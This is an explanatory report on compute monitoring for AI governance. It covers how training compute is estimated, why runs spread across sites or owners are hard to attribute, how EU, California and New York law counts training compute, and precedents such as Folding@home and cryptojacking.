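# Compute monitoring for AI governance: why fragments of distributed computation are hard to attribute to a single training run

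## What a compute monitor counts, and what makes computation one training run

Compute monitoring is the effort by governments, and by firms acting for them, to measure how much computation a developer uses to train an AI model. Some rules already depend on that amount. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. So far, regulators mostly rely on the figure the developer reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found no independent technical means of checking that figure in any of them.

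A monitor would need to know the total computation used to train one model. If the developer trained it in one building, on its own machines, over a few months, the monitor only has to measure that computation. But training can also be spread across several sites, owners or cloud accounts, or have long gaps between its parts. The monitor then sees fragments, each of which may look like an ordinary computing job, and has to work out which ones belong together before adding them up.

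A compute monitor counts floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures the total computation that went into a model, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster.

### Why regulators chose computation

An AI model needs data, algorithms and computing power, which the field calls compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is much easier to regulate than the other two. Once somebody publishes data or algorithms, anyone can easily copy them, and no authority can take them back. Chips, however, are physical objects with a finite capacity. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can refuse others the use of it, and quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations per second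 each performs.

Large clusters are also detectable. Sastry and colleagues cite a cluster of 20,000 H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time), which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Few companies supply or operate such clusters. In early 2024, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography equipment that only ASML produced. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the processors on which most AI training runs, and a few large firms dominated cloud computing.

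Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. Compute fails as a guide for some specialised systems. The paper's example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed.

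The case for governing AI through compute assumed that training would use large machines in large buildings. In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that decentralised training, across many data centres or on lower-grade hardware, might make detection harder if such training became more viable.

### The training step and the 6ND estimate

A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training repeats a short procedure on one batch of tokens after another. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, divides this procedure into three stages. In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token in the batch, and comparing its predictions with the real text gives an error. The backward pass works back through the network to calculate,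 for every weight, how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient. The update then shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

The operations in this procedure are easy to estimate. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations. The backward pass costs roughly twice as much, and *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for programming, gives the reason: it has to compute gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs of each layer. That adds 4N. The sum, 6N per token, goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Multiplied by the number of training tokens D, it becomes the standard estimate of a training run's compute, C, which *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling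 of Language Models* (2024) states in the same form:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, C ≈ 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6×10^22 FLOP. The formula also reproduces a European Commission figure. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission gives 7.5×10^22 FLOP as the training compute for an example model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens.

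The 6ND estimate omits attention, the operation language models use to compare tokens with one another. Attention takes more computation per token as the length of text the model handles at once grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* dropped this term because it was small for the models of the time, but without it 6ND is too low for very long texts.

A bigger difficulty for a monitor is that N and D sit in the developer's own files. The guidelines of the European Commission (2025) accordingly list two ways to estimate training compute, an architecture-based approach that starts from the model and a hardware-based approach that starts from the machines. In its simplest form the hardware calculation is:

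C ≈ number of chips × time × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak rate that a chip achieves, and it differs between two published examples. PPC Land reports another of the Commission's cases, a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s and 6.5×10^23 FLOP, or 4.9×10^14 operations per second for each chip. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a run of 10^26 operations would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, or 2.1×10^14 operations per second for each chip. A monitor who knows the chip-hours exactly can therefore still misjudge the total computation by a factor of two if it assumes the wrong utilisation. Near a threshold, an error that large can determine whether the monitor places the run above or below it.

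Neither formula contains a term for place, owner or date. If ten sites each process 100 billion tokens to train the 10-billion-parameter model above, each site performs 6×10^21 FLOP, and the model's training compute still totals 6×10^22 FLOP.

### What machines in the same run send each other

One chip would take far too long to train a large model, so developers divide the work. In data parallelism, they divide the training text among replicas, each of which is a machine or group of machines with a full copy of the model. Each replica independently runs the forward and backward passes on its share of the batch. The replicas must then pool their gradients before the update, or their weights would diverge. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, this exchange happens once per gradient step. A gradient has one entry for every weight, so at two bytes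 per entry, the 10-billion-parameter model produces a 20-gigabyte gradient each time.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model instead. Each group of chips holds a block of consecutive layers and sends its intermediate results to the next block. During the backward pass, gradients for those results travel the other way. The amount of data sent depends on how much text is being processed, not on the total number of weights, but the links carry traffic in every step. Developers usually combine the two methods and also split individual layers. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, from How To Scale Your Model, calculates the point at which chips start to wait for the network under each scheme.

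Frontier training has needed fast links because of this waiting. In an example from *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), a batch takes 4 seconds to process and 1 second to synchronise, so communication takes up a fifth of the time. Over the public internet, synchronisation might take 60 seconds, and the chips would work for only 4 seconds in every 64, or 6.25% of the time. A home connection would probably take much longer. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* gives a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, at which sending 20 gigabytes would take about 44 minutes.

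In March 2025, the researcher Ege Erdil considered frontier training across ordinary computers almost impossible for this reason, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. The obvious remedy is to synchronise less often, but doing this crudely ruins the model because the replicas diverge and work from outdated gradients. Newer methods such as DiLoCo keep the training stable while each replica takes many steps alone. Kryś and colleagues calculate that synchronising once every 500 steps, or about every 33 minutes, raises the share of time the chips spend working from 6.25% to over 97%.

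### Distributed and decentralised training

Infrequent synchronisation makes two arrangements practical, which policy writers often conflate. Kryś and colleagues propose the term "distributed training" for a run that one party coordinates across several distant sites, and "decentralised training" for a run that uses hardware contributed by a community and has no central coordinator. Large developers use distributed training because few places can supply enough electricity for the biggest runs; OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 are examples.

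Sources differ in how they use "decentralized". Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* applies it to a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run at sites beside 23 gas power plants, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Kryś and colleagues' definitions would make this distributed training, because the sites form one coordinated system on a purpose-built network.

The distinction determines whom a monitor should ask about a run. A company that trains at six sites has the full record, so the monitor has to check whether the company's account is true. In a decentralised run, each contributor may know only its own share. In practice, most decentralised networks still have a central server that handles synchronisation or an organisation that assigns work and oversees the machines, and either could hold useful records. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training protocol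 was yet fully decentralised, though some developers were aiming for this.

### Three steps of attribution

To attribute scattered computation to one training run, a monitor has to answer three questions:

1. Classification: is this machine training a model?
2. Linking: do these fragments belong to the same model?
3. Summing: does their total cross the threshold?

Heim, Fist and colleagues list features for identifying a frontier training run as of 2024: tens of thousands of chips, fairly constant utilisation, characteristic traffic between machines, and little communication with the outside world. They report that classifiers using measurements from inside the machines were 95% accurate at telling apart AI jobs of ten model types. They caution that this accuracy may not carry over to a working cloud, because the researchers who tested the classifiers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few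 kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to mislead them. A 5% error rate is also high. If one job in a hundred is a large training run and the classifier errs 5% of the time in both directions, it would raise about five false alarms for every correct one.

Scattered training also weakens the signs used to recognise a training run. One sign is the size of a job, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates it as a poor signal between states, since a government in effect controls all the customers and can divide the work among them. Another is internet traffic, which Heim, Anderljung and colleagues note is constant for a cluster serving customers, while a training cluster typically reads data stored on site. A replica that synchronises over the internet does not fit this pattern.

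Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model after its main training, makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. According to Kryś and colleagues, it can involve a thousand forward passes for each backward pass, and a machine that only generates trial answers returns text and scores, not gradients. From outside, that machine looks much like one answering customers, and it does about 2N operations per token instead of 6N because it runs no backward pass.

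Linking depends mainly on the exchange of weights or gradients, which replicas of one model need in order to synchronise and unrelated jobs have no reason to make. Heim, Fist and colleagues therefore treat traffic between machines as an indication that the machines share a workload, even when the workload can't be identified. This traffic is heavy inside a conventional data centre. If the 10-billion-parameter model synchronises at every 4-second step, each replica sends 20 gigabytes each time, an average of 40 gigabits per second. Synchronising every 500 steps reduces the average to 80 megabits per second, not far above the capacity of the home connection in Epoch AI's example.

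Replicas that train in parallel must still synchronise, because otherwise they become different models, but synchronising less often gives the monitor far fewer events to match up. Kryś and colleagues think that data volumes, together with the internet addresses a cluster communicates with, might still reveal that parallel fragments belong to the same run. They expect this to be difficult unless cloud providers share information, and they think a developer could probably mask the pattern. Fragments that run one after another leave even less evidence, since the weights need to pass between them only once. Pipeline parallelism may be easier to monitor, because whether developers could cut its traffic as sharply was still an open question when Kryś and colleagues wrote.

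Once the right fragments are identified, measuring a training run takes little more than addition. Missing a fragment makes the total too low, and including an unrelated job makes it too high. A monitor cannot tell from hardware measurements which error has occurred. As Heim, Fist and colleagues point out, the same chips over the same weeks could carry one large run, several small ones or a model serving the public. The computation a customer's chips performed, or could have performed, is therefore only an upper limit on what went into any single model.

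### Who can observe what

No single party holds the evidence for all three steps across different owners. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect violations, and Ansari assesses twenty hardware-level mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Together with Heim, Fist and colleagues' account of cloud providers, these works give a fair picture of what each party could detect.

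| Observer | What it can observe | What it cannot observe | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Number and type of chips sold, first buyer | Use of the chips after delivery | Upper limit for summing |
| Cloud provider | Customer identity, chips and hours rented, power draw, traffic between machines | Customers' code and data, work done elsewhere | All three steps, on its own premises |
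| Internet provider | Volume and timing of traffic, addresses at both ends | Content of encrypted traffic, activity inside a site | Linking |
| Power company | Electricity use of a site over time | What kind of computing uses it | Rough summing |
| Satellite operator | Large buildings, cooling equipment, heat | What the computers are doing | Finding sites |
| Inspector | Chips on the premises, records, staff | Activity between visits, undeclared sites | Classification and summing, if logs exist |

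Cloud providers are in the strongest position to monitor compute, and they need little new equipment because they already collect billing data and monitor the health of their clusters. However, each provider can observe only its own customers.

Chip makers could one day observe much more. Ansari notes that the H100 already contains counters for operations, data transfer and power, but they were designed for debugging and would not withstand an owner determined to tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips with it were in use.

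Monitoring through power companies and satellites works best on the large sites that scattered training avoids. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, according to Ansari. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, a small fraction of the 25 megawatts that a cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw. A meter reading alone also could not distinguish training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published false-positive rate for detection by power use. Wasil and colleagues list computing spread over several smaller sites as an important limit of remote methods.

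Ansari rates on-site inspection of data centres as usable today, though laborious and never continuous. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity to find out what a data centre has been training, rather than just how many chips it holds.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish checking what a developer has declared from establishing that nothing undeclared is going on. Undeclared activity could take place in known data centres or on unreported hardware, which may include "large, decentralized collections of AI chips". Technical work has concentrated on declared sites. For instance, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a timestamped digital fingerprint of all traffic into and out of a data centre, so that the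 operator could later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The proposal does not cover undeclared hardware.

Internet providers have the least developed role of all. They can observe traffic between sites that belong to different owners, which is the evidence most needed to link the parts of a run once it leaves a single cloud. None of the ten methods in Wasil and colleagues relies on internet providers, nor do any of Ansari's twenty mechanisms.

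## What the law counts as one training run

A monitor who had found every fragment of computation would still have to know which ones the law counts as part of a training run. Developing a commercial model takes trial runs, data generation, one long main run and often months of further adjustment, some of it by other companies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. They leave out trial runs and fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Lawmakers have mostly counted more than the final pre-training run, but they differ on what else to include.

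### Thresholds in force, pending and revoked

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the first compute threshold to take effect. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also required reports on computing clusters in a single data centre with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to require both kinds of report regularly, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked the order.

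A requirement to report computing capacity does not depend on where a training run begins and ends, and a proposed treaty would apply the same approach to clusters as small as 16 H100s. Under the order, though, a developer with several smaller data centres did not have to report any of them, however much computation they performed together.

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). It also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers of models above that threshold must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee puts the revenue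 threshold for "large" at $500 million, up from $100 million in an earlier version of the bill.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compared SB 53 with RAISE on liability when RAISE was still a bill. That comparison does not settle how New York will treat fine-tuning or generated data.

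The European Union has two compute thresholds. Under the first, set out in guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smaller models among its examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained for research, were not typical of the models the AI Act should cover.

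The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its provider, usually the firm that develops it and places it on the EU market, must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not these duties (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

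### The European count

For models below the systemic-risk threshold, the guidelines count only computation that contributes directly to updating the model's weights. To determine whether a model has crossed that threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a provider must use cumulative training compute, which includes all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The same model can therefore have two different training totals under the Act.

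The cumulative total includes fine-tuning. It also includes reinforcement learning, which the guidelines don't name, because it updates the weights. The computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material produced by another model, counts if the data isn't publicly accessible, even for samples the provider rejects. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. The computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, because the Commission thinks a provider may be unable to distinguish that data from other public data.

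Other exclusions depend on what the computation was for. Evaluations and safety tests do not count, and neither do exploratory experiments that produce only knowledge for the researchers. A provider can also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and the training of the parent model in distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the parent's outputs.

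In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain why the boundary was hard to draw. They write that most of a model's capability used to come from one distinct pre-training phase, but newer methods blur the phases, and frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. They recommended counting compute by default and excluding it only when it meets stated criteria. They added that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

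Under the Commission's guidelines, a model begins with its large pre-training run, and whatever its provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. Compute from two training periods years apart can therefore count toward one total. The Act's explanatory text is narrower and refers to activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment". But under the guidelines, a provider whose model starts below 10^25 FLOP should keep tracking its total compute for as long as the model exists.

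An outside firm that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the firm cannot learn or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below this level, according to its *General FAQ*. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a fixed cutoff of 3×10^25 operations to decide when fine-tuning a covered model produced a separate one.

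The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### California's shorter rule

SB 53's definition is much shorter. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it counts the compute used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Synthetic data and discarded experiments are not on the list. A developer could argue that generating training data is separate from the training run, though a regulator could answer that the run can't take place without its data.

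It is also unclear whose computation counts toward the threshold. Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI* describes a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. This works well when one firm does all the training, but if one firm trains a model to just below 10^26 and another trains it past that point, either could plausibly claim not to have trained a frontier model.

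### One model, three firms

A hypothetical case shows how much the totals can differ. Firm A uses 3×10^25 operations on experiments that it discards, then 7×10^25 to pre-train a base model. Firm B, an independent company, licenses the model and uses 2×10^25 operations to train it further with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Firm C uses another 2×10^25 operations to generate the text that Firm B trains on.

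| Way of counting | What goes into the sum | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings from every chip | Everything, including discarded experiments | 1.4×10^26 | No legal meaning |
| EU, Firm C's data private | Base model, further training, generated data | 1.1×10^26 | Above 10^25 |
| EU, Firm C's data public | Base model, further training | 9×10^25 | Above 10^25 |
| California, listed items only | Base model, further training | 9×10^25 | Below 10^26 |
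| California, if generated data counts | Base model, further training, generated data | 1.1×10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Executive Order 14110, on the usual pre-training estimate | Base model | 7×10^25 | Below 10^26 |

In Europe, the base model alone is far above 10^25, so Firm A has systemic-risk duties whatever the others do. Whether Firm B has them too depends on Firm C's data. The threshold for Firm B is a third of the base model's 7×10^25, or about 2.3×10^25, and Firm B's own training falls just short of that. If Firm C's data is private and counts towards the modification, Firm B's figure doubles to 4×10^25 and it becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model. If Firm C puts the same data on a public website, Firm B is below the threshold, even though the computation is the same in both cases.

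Firm B's position also depends on what Firm A discloses. If Firm A keeps its total secret and Firm B cannot estimate it, the limit drops to 3.3×10^24 operations, and Firm B's training used about six times that. Even a disclosed figure may leave it unclear whether Firm B exceeds the limit, because the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. If Firm A reports 7×10^25, the true amount could be anywhere from 4.9×10^25 to 9.1×10^25. A third of that is between 1.6×10^25 and 3.0×10^25, so Firm B's 2×10^25 could be above or below the limit. If Firm B were working on Firm A's behalf, these calculations would be irrelevant, because its training would become part of Firm A's model.

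If Firm B counts Firm A's operations as well as its own, the result in California depends on how the law treats the generated data. If each firm counts only its own training, neither reaches 10^26 operations under any reading of the law. The outcome in New York will also depend on how the RAISE Act treats generated data and inherited training.

### Merged models and separately trained experts

Developers can also combine models after training, for instance by averaging their weights, which takes very little computation. Under the EU guidelines, the provider has to include the compute used to train all the combined weights. Two models trained with 6×10^24 operations each, both below the systemic-risk threshold, would therefore become one model of 1.2×10^25 operations, which is above it. A monitor might have no warning of this, because the two models never needed to synchronise during training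 and may have come from unconnected companies.

The total compute of a merged model is ambiguous when its source models share a base model. Suppose two teams start from the same base model, trained with 4×10^24 operations, each adds 2×10^24, and a third party merges the results. The total is 8×10^24 if the base is counted once and 1.2×10^25 if it is counted twice, as part of each model's history. The guidelines do not address this case, though their general principle of counting compute that contributed to the model's capabilities supports counting the base once.

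Separately trained experts are even harder to classify as one run or several. A developer could train ten specialised models with 2×10^24 operations each and add a router, a small program that passes each question to the most suitable model. If the developer fuses the ten into a single set of weights, the total would probably be 2×10^25 under the rule on combined weights. If the experts remain separate and the router combines only their answers, the developer could describe them as ten models, each at a fifth of the threshold. Users might notice no difference between the two products. The Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk on the basis of its capabilities and reach, but it would first have to decide what counts as the model.

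### Does decentralised training undo compute thresholds?

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, thought compute thresholds would fail even before training became decentralized. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after the veto of SB 1047, he argues that as computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small developers, so lawmakers have to raise it. But developers also learn to get the same capability from less compute, so the higher threshold misses models as capable as those the old one covered. He adds that OpenAI's o1 models gained ability by working longer on each answer, which training compute does not measure.

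Ball also argues that decentralised training, by which he means any training across several data centres, could make training "less legible to the state", since developers could divide 10^26 operations in many ways. His main example is know-your-customer rules for data centres. If these apply only to customers above a certain amount of computation, a customer who spreads the work over several facilities may stay below that amount at each one. He worried that some actor other than the leading American companies would do this.

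Ball did not know whether anyone could train one model across facilities with different owners or different kinds of chips, or how many sites a run could span. He thought training on millions of personal devices was unlikely. He still expected progress, because large companies, start-ups, universities and Chinese developers under export controls would all benefit from it.

His argument is partly about the law and partly about observation, and the evidence for each part is different. None of the model thresholds above depends on where the training takes place, so a developer that spreads a run over a hundred sites has the same duties. But spreading a run does defeat a threshold that applies to one facility or customer, as in the know-your-customer proposals, or to one cluster, as in the second trigger of the executive order.

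In a 2025 Transformer article, researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz responded to the worry that distributed training would be hard to observe. They said that only around a dozen companies own enough data centre computing power to train frontier models, even by combining several sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. If cloud providers shared their usage data, they could reveal a customer who had split a run among them. On this account, secret construction is unlikely because even the smaller sites would be conspicuous and need large new fibre links between them.

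This reply holds only if the monitor cares just about frontier runs. Heim, Fist and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. At the same utilisation and over the same period, a run at the EU's 10^25 threshold would need 6,000, and one at the 10^23 that marks a general-purpose model would need 60. Far more organisations can find 6,000 chips than 60,000, and too many have access to 60 for a monitor to keep a short list. Unless lawmakers raise their thresholds as the frontier advances, concentrated ownership will help less each year, so Ball's first objection weakens the answer to his second.

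The reply also assumes that cloud providers will share what they know across companies and borders, and that training will still need large sites and heavy data traffic. *Transformer* itself doubts the last point. Reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges between chips, so a shift towards it could remove the need for the large sites and fibre projects that make developers easy to find. Ege Erdil told the magazine that researchers did not yet understand this kind of training well.

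On present evidence, the reply is convincing for the largest runs, where the cost of the hardware is enough to identify the possible developers. It is less helpful for attribution, because a company's chip count gives only an upper limit on the compute used to train any single model.

### Reporting a total and discovering one

Ball's critics and defenders can both be right because a duty to report is separate from a regulator's ability to find out. The European system relies on the duty to report. A provider must estimate its cumulative total before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 operations, the provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission, giving the estimate to two significant figures and explaining its calculation. This works as well for a run spread over many sites as for a run in one building, provided that one organisation knows how much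 compute all the sites use. Under the guidelines, when a consortium has a model developed and places it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator, and otherwise the consortium itself.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model itself. These powers are strong against a company whose model the Commission already suspects, but they do not help it identify which companies to suspect. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations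 for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the Commission body in charge, has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and plans to reserve its formal powers for cases where those discussions fall short.

A regulator needs evidence from sources other than the developer's management to discover a false or missing report. Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers, monitoring large clusters, and comparing estimates based on hardware with estimates based on the model. SB 53 extends whistleblower protections, which may be more useful for scattered training than any measurement of compute, because an employee can know that jobs in five places belong to one model.

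Erben and colleagues list external verification as an advantage of compute thresholds, because a cloud provider could potentially confirm how much computation a customer used without access to the customer's secrets. The European counting rules make this measurement harder to use, because whether an operation counts can depend on whether the resulting data became public, whether an experiment ended up in the final weights, or whether a job was training or testing. In the example above, a cloud provider with perfect meters would record 10^26 operations for Firm A, but the meters would not show that 3×10^25 of them went into discarded experiments.

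## Computing on other people's internet-connected devices

A duty to report works best when one organisation knows what its own machines did. Monitoring would be much harder if the machines belonged to a very large number of people, some of whom might not know they were taking part. Volunteer science projects have already drawn a great deal of computation from people's devices, and criminals use some devices without their owners' permission.

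### Folding@home's peak, counted three ways

Folding@home, founded in 2000, uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. In *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) report that it grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months after it began studying the coronavirus. They conservatively estimate its peak at 1.01×10^18 operations per second, from about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores. That was five times the peak of Summit, then the fastest conventional supercomputer.

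Epoch AI uses a higher peak of 2.43×10^18 operations per second. At that rate, 100 days of computing would total about 2×10^25 operations, which Epoch AI compares to the training of GPT-4. At the lower rate, the total would be 8.7×10^24. The EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 lies between these totals, so whether a 100-day training run would cross it depends on which estimate is used.

The totals depend on which machines are counted. Zimmerman and colleagues counted devices that took part during a three-day window and assumed that each was slower than a graphics card from before 2015. According to the hardware news site AnandTech, the project's public totals included every machine that had returned work in the previous 50 days, even if its owner had since switched it off.

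The estimate also depends on how operations are counted. Zimmerman and colleagues converted each GPU's work into the number of operations an ordinary PC processor would need to do it, which roughly doubles the GPU figure. Without the conversion, their assumptions give about 5.3×10^17 operations per second, or 4.6×10^24 in 100 days.

Folding@home's researchers had to estimate how much computing power they had, even though their own servers handed out all the work. Volunteers were anonymous, owned very different hardware and turned it on and off at will. An outside monitor would have even less information.

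### Why simulations divide more easily than training

Folding@home works because its designers found a way to split one enormous simulation into small ones that run independently. A volunteer's machine downloads one of these "work units", runs it for tens of minutes to a few days, and contacts the server again only when it has finished. If the machine drops out, the project loses only that work unit.

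Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters, needed about 235,000 updates. If its replicas had exchanged full gradients over home connections after every update, each exchange would have taken about 8 days and the whole run about 5,000 years. Synchronising less often reduces this delay, but the replicas still have to combine their results repeatedly.

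In one stage of the coronavirus project, each round of simulations depended on the results of the last. To find out how the virus's spike protein opens, the researchers ran 22 short simulations, ranked the results, started 22 more from the most promising ones and repeated this for 22 rounds. They ran this stage on Microsoft's cloud, then gave Folding@home's volunteers a wide range of starting points from it to simulate separately.

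Kryś and colleagues therefore warn against translating Folding@home's raw speed into AI terms. They calculate that GPUs supplied about 94% of that speed, so the millions of ordinary processor cores added little. The 2×10^25 figure is best read as the amount of arithmetic volunteers could supply, without accounting for the time their machines would spend waiting for one another.

Some AI work is almost as easy to divide among machines as protein simulation. Machines that generate training text or trial answers need a copy of the model, but not each other's results. Prime Intellect, a start-up that builds decentralised training networks, has run a project of this kind, SYNTHETIC-2, to produce synthetic data. Under the EU guidelines, the computation used to generate such data counts towards the 10^25 threshold if the data stays private. A volunteer network could therefore add to a model's legal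 total even if none of its devices calculated a gradient.

### Parasitic computing

Folding@home's volunteers have to install a program. In 2001, Albert-László Barabási, Vincent Freeh and two colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* on what they called parasitic computing, in which web servers with no special program installed did small calculations for a stranger.

*Anatomy of a Parasitic Computer* (Freeh, 2002) explains how researchers got other people's servers to do calculations for them. Messages on the internet carry a checksum, a number the receiving computer uses to check whether the contents arrived undamaged. The receiver adds up the contents, compares the result with the checksum and discards the message if they disagree. The researchers wrote messages in which this check was also a sum they wanted done. A reply from the server in effect confirmed their answer, and silence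 meant it was wrong. Any calculation can be built from enough additions and comparisons, so in principle the servers formed a general-purpose computer.

The method was useless in practice. Freeh estimates that sending a message took several hundred times as much work as the addition it performed. The lack of a reply was also ambiguous, because the network sometimes loses messages, so the sender had to ask again to be sure. At one addition per message and a billion messages a second, the 6×10^22 operations needed to train a 10-billion-parameter AI model on 1 trillion tokens would take nearly two million years.

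Freeh's group also developed rules that detected the technique. He did not think a cleverer version could extract much more work from checksums, because the calculation is too simple, but he reports that many people expected some other internet protocol to be worth exploiting. For a monitor, the experiment matters mainly because it showed that an ordinary service can carry the results of a calculation.

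### How people notice cryptojacking

Cryptojacking is using someone else's device without permission to run the calculations that earn cryptocurrency. It is a much closer precedent for covert computing than the Notre Dame experiment, because criminals do it for profit and security firms look for it.

Mining on a small device earns very little. In Scientific American's *How Cryptojacking Can Corrupt the Internet of Things*, the security firm LMG Security describes hacking a web camera in its laboratory and installing mining software. The camera earned about three-quarters of a cent in a day, so ten thousand would earn about $75 a day. Cloud servers are far more productive, and *CryptoGuard* (2025), which presents a detector for them, describes mining on hijacked servers as a greater threat than mining in web browsers. The shift to cloud servers makes monitoring somewhat easier because cloud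 providers already meter their customers.

Estimates of how common cryptojacking is have varied widely. *STRIKE* (2026), a classification of cybercrime, cites a report by the security company Symantec that incidents grew by 8,500% between 2017 and 2018. Mining in browsers then fell sharply when Coinhive, the service that had popularised it, closed in 2019. According to *Performance analysis of common browser extensions for cryptojacking detection* (2025), the drop lasted until criminals moved to other services. Such counts include only detected cases, and nobody knows what share of all cases they represent.

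The usual signs of mining on an infected device are heat, noise, slowness and fast battery drain. *STRIKE* lists common indicators that include unusual processor activity, especially on a machine that should be idle, and connections to mining pools, which are servers that hand out work to many miners and divide the proceeds. A pool's address can link infected devices that have nothing else in common. *CryptoGuard* describes MagTracer, a system that has detected mining on GPUs from the magnetic signals the chips give off.

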